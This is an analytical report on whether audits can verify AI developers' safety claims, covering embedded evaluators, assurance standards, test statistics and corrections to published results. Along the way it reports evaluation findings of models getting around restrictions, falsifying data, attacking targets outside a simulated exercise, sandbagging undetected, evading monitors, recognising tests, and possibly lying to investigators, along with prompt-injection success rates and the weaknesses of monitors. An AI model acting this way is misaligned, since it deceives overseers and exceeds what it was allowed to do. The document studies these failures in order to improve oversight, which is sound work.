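The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that they were slow to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They could not rule out that it had lied to them. A financial auditor would not ask the client's employees to examine a fraud in which some of their colleagues took part. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI, and they spot-checked what they could. Using another company's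 model might have reduced the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let its confidential transcripts leave the company or run the rival model in-house.

#### Who controlled the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators stated that they had marked every place where OpenAI redacted something important to their conclusions.

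In a footnote, the reviewers also admitted knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They said this influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Work has started at Anthropic, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four organizations on narrower terms.

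#### METR at Anthropic

Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question the redactions without revealing what they cover.

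METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so for now Anthropic can stop it from publishing.

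On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Under the new terms, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

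METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Financial auditors do not publish their evidence either, but a regulator can read their working papers, and nobody has an equivalent right to read METR's. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might reach a different conclusion. The redactions prevent outside experts from examining that evidence themselves.

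#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
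- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs late in a model's training.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it finds.

Goodfire's role is partly that of a consultant, so someone else should judge any fixes it helps to make.

The terms of the Apollo project are the best known. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will be able to see relevant code, data and training results, and to question versions of a model from different stages of training. But their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for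 technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unflattering. Apollo gave no start date when it announced the project.

Apollo can publish its own conclusions and explain the limits on its work, while OpenAI can restrict the evidence Apollo cites. The promise about unflattering information is hard to enforce, because Apollo cannot judge the reason for withholding a document it has never seen. In a financial audit, a client that significantly restricts the auditor's work would ordinarily get a disclaimer of opinion.

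Critics doubt that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the program falls short, though he welcomes it and considers the four organizations credible. He notes that OpenAI presented the program as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

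The Accord is easier to meet because it asks for an outside assessment of controls and does not promise anyone the access an employee has. Narrower access also has some advantages. An assessor with one well-defined question may answer it more thoroughly in four months than one who is free to look at everything, and a leak by the assessor would do OpenAI less harm. But OpenAI helps choose the questions, and an assessor confined to them could easily miss a problem elsewhere in the company.

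## Whether an audit could verify an AI safety claim

Whether an auditor could give an opinion on a developer's safety claim depends largely on the kind of claim.

### Five kinds of safety claim

Developers mix several kinds of claim in their system cards. The examples below come from Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and from OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released that September.

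| Kind of claim | Example | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A past event | "We ran a set of evaluations under our Responsible Scaling Policy" | Opus 4.8 |
| Compliance with a policy | "Workloads that were not compliant with these safeguards were paused" | Astra |
| A safeguard's operation | "we have now expanded our internal monitoring to cover all tool-using Astra traffic" | Astra |
| A model's ability or tendency | "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Astra |
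| A forecast of low risk | "Sonnet 5 poses very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models" | Sonnet 5 |

A developer often supports a claim about a model's alignment with a claim about a test result. OpenAI bases its claim about Astra's alignment partly on a simulation in which Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redid the last turn of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI ran this simulation and counted the flags correctly, but Astra might still be no better aligned than Sol in ordinary use.

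### The argument for auditability

The argument that an auditor could give reasonable assurance on a safety claim needs seven premises:

1. The claim is definite.
2. Agreed criteria exist for judging it.
3. The auditor can get evidence that the developer does not control.
4. The auditor can set a tolerable error.
5. The audited system is the one people later use.
6. The auditor is competent and free to report bad news.
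7. Someone later finds and corrects wrong reports.

Financial audits don't always meet these conditions either. Wirecard's auditor, for example, accepted letters from a trustee whom Wirecard had chosen.

### Definite claims

"Better aligned" has no agreed meaning. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received fewer flags than Sol for deception but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords. A customer who worries most about stolen passwords could reasonably call Astra less aligned.

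OpenAI could answer this objection by claiming only that Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. That claim is definite but less useful to a customer who wants to know how Astra will behave in their own business.

Claims about safeguards can be definite and still useful. OpenAI has said that if its monitor raises an alarm during training or testing, and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". An auditor could list a month's alarms, compare the times and check that the pauses happened, though "expected to" leaves some room for argument.

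Claims about past events, compliance with a clear policy, and a model's result on a named test also meet the first premise, but most forecasts don't. For example, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. An auditor could not determine which phrase was right without a probability attached to each.

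### Suitable criteria

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past accounts. Before accepting the work, the auditor must decide whether the criteria for judging the subject have five characteristics. The table applies these characteristics to OpenAI's flags, using the explanations in ciferi's guide for auditors.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible problem with the flags |
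|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The criteria help readers make decisions | Coding tasks at OpenAI may differ from a customer's work |
| Completeness | They leave out nothing that matters | OpenAI tracks 11 categories of misbehavior, and readers may care about others |
| Reliability | They allow reasonably consistent judgements | Two graders may disagree about what a reasonable user would object to |
| Neutrality | They are free from bias | OpenAI wrote the scale and its own monitor applied it |
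| Understandability | Readers will not interpret them in very different ways | "Severity 3" means little without its definition |

Developers write many of their own criteria, including the risk thresholds they must follow under the Illinois law. An audit is still possible, but the auditor has more to do. According to ciferi's *What are criteria (in assurance)?*, auditors can presume that established criteria are suitable, but not criteria a company wrote itself.

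If the criteria are unsuitable and the client won't change them, an auditor following ISAE 3000 must refuse the work unless the law requires the auditor to accept it. The Illinois law requires developers to hire an auditor but doesn't require any particular firm to take the job. An auditor who discovers the problem after starting must consider withdrawing, and can't give a clean conclusion while the criteria remain unsuitable.

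ISAE 3000 also requires that readers have access to the criteria, which could help a developer train a model to pass. An AI auditor could publish its definition of serious misbehavior and the pass mark but keep the test scenarios secret, as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. OpenAI built some of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have trained on them. In one of these tests, the model met a warning or restriction during a task, and Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

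Suitable criteria are easiest to find for claims about past events and about compliance with a detailed policy. Claims about safeguards also require a standard for how well the safeguards should work. Tests can provide criteria for claims about particular abilities and tendencies, but no accepted criteria exist for a forecast that catastrophic risk is low.

### Evidence the developer does not control

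An auditor can check a company's bank balance by writing to the bank, but often no outsider can confirm how a developer trained its model. The developer owns the model, keeps the logs and employs most of the people who witnessed the training.

Brundage and colleagues describe how auditors could rely less on the developer's word. At the second of their four assurance levels, auditors would see samples of logs and records of computing power, and would repeat some of the developer's tests. Higher levels would include cryptographically protected logs, which can make later changes detectable. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits at the two lower levels may catch errors but are less likely to catch fraud.

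Computing records could provide a cross-check on safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If a cloud company supplied the computers, its records might show that the developer had switched monitoring off. But OpenAI's computing use varies a lot between tasks, so a small gap in monitoring would be hard to spot.

An auditor can create evidence about a model's abilities by testing it. One success can establish that a model can write working malware, but repeated failures are weaker evidence that it can't. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring.

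The third premise therefore holds best for abilities a tester has seen. It can hold for past events, compliance and safeguards if the auditor can compare independent records. It is weakest for forecasts because some of the most important evidence does not exist yet.

### What 30,000 clean trials show

Suppose an auditor runs a model 30,000 times on tasks chosen at random from its ordinary use, and it never fails. As with a sample of invoices, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, because a model that failed that often would have about a 5% chance of passing every trial (0.9999^30,000). For large samples with no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

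If customers ran the model 10 million times a day, a rate just under this limit would still produce almost 1,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every failure and that the trials are independent.

Repeated trials of the same task may not be independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed at another third. If safety failures follow a similar pattern, running 300 scenarios 100 times each would be little better than running each once. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate could then be as high as 1 in 100.

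#### Attackers who search for failures

Random trials measure failures in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for an unusual request that works and then repeats it. If one request in a million defeated a model's safeguards, the auditor's 30,000 trials would have a 3% chance of including such a request.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, tried 1,810 known attacks on Astra. Each attack used instructions hidden in material such as web pages to try to make an AI agent do something harmful. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol.

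In OpenAI's own automated test of such attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, but repeated attempts alone can make a low failure rate much more serious. If each attempt has an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker has a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 19% chance in 100. A safety claim about attackers should therefore state the number of attempts, as OpenAI does in another test.

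#### Changed conditions

In one of Apollo Research's tests, Astra worked on a simulated research project about the welfare of AI models. Astra never falsified data in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do. By the usual calculation, its failure rate with that prompt was below about 1 in 6,700. But in 10,000 runs with the baseline prompt, Astra falsified data 17 times, or about once in 590 runs, which is more than ten times that limit.

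The UK's AISI put Astra in a simulated cybersecurity exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. An auditor who tested only the clearer instructions would have greatly underestimated the risk under the vaguer ones.

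#### Models that recognize tests

A model may also behave differently because it thinks it is being tested. Apollo found that Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

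Suppose the model recognizes half of the 30,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 15,000 are informative, so the 95% limit doubles to about 1 in 5,000. If the model recognizes all of them, the trials show nothing about how it behaves on tasks it doesn't recognize as tests. An auditor can't determine how many trials the model recognized just by reading its reasoning, because the model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

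Recognizing a test may also make a model look less safe. Astra often considered whether AISI's exercise was a simulation, and it might have attacked only because it thought the targets were fake. That would be only partly reassuring, since AISI noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the claim that Astra behaves better than Sol, but not a claim that Astra's failure rate is below a particular limit.

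### Tolerable error and catastrophic harm

ISAE 3000 requires auditors to consider materiality for safety claims as well as for accounts. Materiality allows for small errors, such as a profit figure that is 1% too high, which an investor may not care about. That allowance seems wrong for catastrophes, because even one engineered pandemic would be material.

However, no amount of testing can show that the failure rate is zero, so someone still has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Suppose people use a model a billion times a year and a government will accept a 1% annual chance that it causes a catastrophe. The tolerable failure rate is then about 1 in 100 billion uses. To support that limit with 95% confidence, an auditor would need about 300 billion trials without a catastrophe, equal to 300 years of use.

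Materiality therefore makes sense for catastrophic harm, but random trials can't show that a model meets such a strict limit. Choosing 1% is also a political decision that neither an auditor nor a developer should make alone.

Developers might reply that they also monitor the model. How much monitoring reduces the risk depends on whether the model's failures and the monitor's are independent. If they are, a model that attempts something catastrophic once in a million uses, watched by a monitor that misses one attempt in 1,000, would make one undetected attempt in a billion uses. But a model capable of planning a catastrophe may also be good at hiding it. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol could and sometimes evaded monitors when told to. Financial auditors face the same difficulty when the managers who commit a fraud can also override the controls.

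The idea of a material weakness is more useful here because it covers what a control could let through, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. An auditor could count as material any gap that would let a catastrophic action go unnoticed. A single unmonitored training run might qualify, but a mistyped date in a test log would not.

An auditor can set a tolerable error for claims about past events, compliance, safeguards, and tendencies that cause frequent but limited harm. Someone could also set a limit for a forecast of low catastrophic risk, but the auditor could not verify by testing that the forecast is within it.

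### The audited system and the system in use

A developer can change a model's behavior without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift", and their examples include new instructions, a looser filter and access to another tool. They also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly approves the main public product but misses a riskier version inside the company.

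They suggest that auditors compare statistical signatures of the tested and released models to confirm that they match. This could catch a substituted model, but the auditor would also have to check the filters and tools used with the released model. They also propose that findings lapse when conditions change, which would help with later alterations.

A claim about one model can also depend on an assessment of another. In its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on its earlier assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. Anthropic later became less certain about such risks, so an auditor who had approved the Opus 5 claim would have needed to re-examine it.

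Later updates to a model don't affect claims about past events, such as whether Anthropic ran a test in May. Claims about compliance and safeguards can remain useful for a stated period if the auditor keeps checking for changes. Claims about a model's tendencies hold only while the model and its working conditions stay similar, and forecasts depend on changes that nobody has made yet.

### Competence and freedom to report bad news

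Under ISAE 3000, the lead auditor must be trained in assurance and know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. The auditor can use outside experts but must check their competence and objectivity. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them work for developers or depend on developers for access to the models. The Gujarat experiment showed how badly auditors can misreport when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

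Outsiders can already report bad news. OpenAI's system card includes AISI's finding that Astra created fake identities and wrote malicious code in simulations, and Apollo's warning about its own results. But the developer often controls what outsiders can examine. Apollo could not compare Astra's awareness of tests with Sol's because it had not had access to Sol's reasoning.

ISAE 3000 normally requires an auditor to refuse an engagement if the client proposes limits that would prevent the auditor from reaching a conclusion. The rule only helps if the auditor can afford to lose the client, or if no other firm would accept the same limits.

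The premise is easiest to satisfy for past events, compliance and ordinary controls, because auditors already know how to trace records and test approvals. Claims about tendencies require expertise that far fewer people have. For forecasts, even competent and independent experts may disagree about which evidence matters.

### Correcting published results

A US-listed company that concludes its accounts are no longer reliable must warn investors within four business days. Researchers who publish AI test results have no comparable general duty, but two of them made substantial corrections in 2026.

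#### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β]

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software had mistakenly penalized steep curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow and tended to overstate the horizons of the strongest models.

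METR corrected this on 3 March 2026 and recorded the change in one line of its update log. On 20 March, METR (2026) explained that the correction had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It also showed how much other choices affected the results. For example, leaving out publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's corrected horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The correction was smaller than METR's stated uncertainty, which was often a factor of two in each direction. Whether it was material depends on the reader's purpose. A 20% change might matter to someone comparing two models but not to someone who only needs a rough idea of progress.

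METR had also changed its results in January because it had increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). This was more like a change of accounting method than the correction of an error.

#### Epoch's mathematics test

Epoch AI, a research organization, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems for testing AI models. In January 2026 it found faults in two of the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the organization regraded existing answers to one problem and reran the other on every model that had scored above 10%.

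A wider review found many more errors. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch promised corrected scores. This resembled the warning a company gives before it restates its accounts, although Epoch did not tell readers to stop using the old scores.

The corrected version appeared on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), 42% of the problems had contained errors. Epoch corrected 135 problems, removed 12 and kept the old version available. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that every model's score rose but the rankings stayed broadly the same. The errors therefore affected estimates of how many problems a model could solve more than judgments of which model was best.

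METR and Epoch both identified the problem, explained it and published new figures. But no regulator could have set them a deadline or punished them for keeping quiet. They also had less to lose than a developer that finds an error in the evidence that its own product is safe.

#### What would oblige a developer to correct a system card?

Developers already make some corrections. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic logged that it had changed one score from 70.7% to 70.6%. It also narrowed the wording of a commitment from "all future models" above a certain level of ability to "all future frontier models", to match its promise in an earlier card. The score change is trivial, but the new wording could affect which models the commitment covers.

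Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the alignment tests' limitations, noting that an absence of failures does not establish reliability. Nineteen days after release, it revised Astra's health scores because it had set up the test incorrectly. Someone who had read only the first version might have been too confident in the results.

Outsiders can help catch unannounced edits. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to published documents, recorded an update to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card and found that only some links had changed. But a tracker can't detect an error the developer has left in place.

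Existing law might sometimes require a correction. Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this ban could arguably apply to a developer that knowingly leaves a false result online. Investors in a listed developer might also have a claim if the false statement was material to them and caused their loss. Neither route gives the developer a clear deadline for making the correction.

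An audit contract could require the developer to report errors to the auditor within days, and let the auditor publicly withdraw its opinion if the developer refused to correct them. A law could impose the same duties on every large developer, and also require developers to warn readers before corrected results are ready.

Such a rule would work best for past events, test results and specific claims about compliance or safeguards, and would be much harder to apply to forecasts. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" risk resembles a change of estimate, which does not by itself make the earlier statement an error. Even if a catastrophe happened, that would not prove it had been wrong to call it unlikely.

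### Useful audits or false confidence?

An audit of conduct and controls can be useful even if it does not certify that a model is safe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company restarted a large training run on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. An auditor could use computing records to check that the run had stopped, and other records to check that the requirements were in place before it restarted.

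Finding a broken control could also reduce risk directly. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions in the sessions it covers, but a mistake leaves 10% of sessions uncovered. The monitor then misses 19% of dangerous actions overall. If an auditor finds the mistake and the developer fixes it, the share missed falls to 10%, even though nobody has established how often the model attempts such actions.

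The case against such an audit is that people may mistake approval of the controls for approval of the model. In the example, if the developer responds to a clean report by releasing a model that attempts twice as many dangerous actions, slightly more dangerous actions get through than before the audit. Customers may also stop taking their own precautions.

People already tend to read too much into AI test results. A researcher at METR (2026) complained in January that many people overstated the precision of its time horizons and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support. An audit opinion could make this worse, because investors expect more from financial audits than auditors provide.

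Keeping weak controls secret would not solve this problem, and the benefit of fixing them is more certain than the harm from overconfidence. But the report's wording matters. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to consider whether readers will misunderstand wording prescribed by law. If further explanation would not prevent the misunderstanding, they must normally refuse the work. An auditor of AI developers should apply the same test when a developer requests a general opinion that its model is "safe", and offer separate opinions on the controls and conduct it can check.
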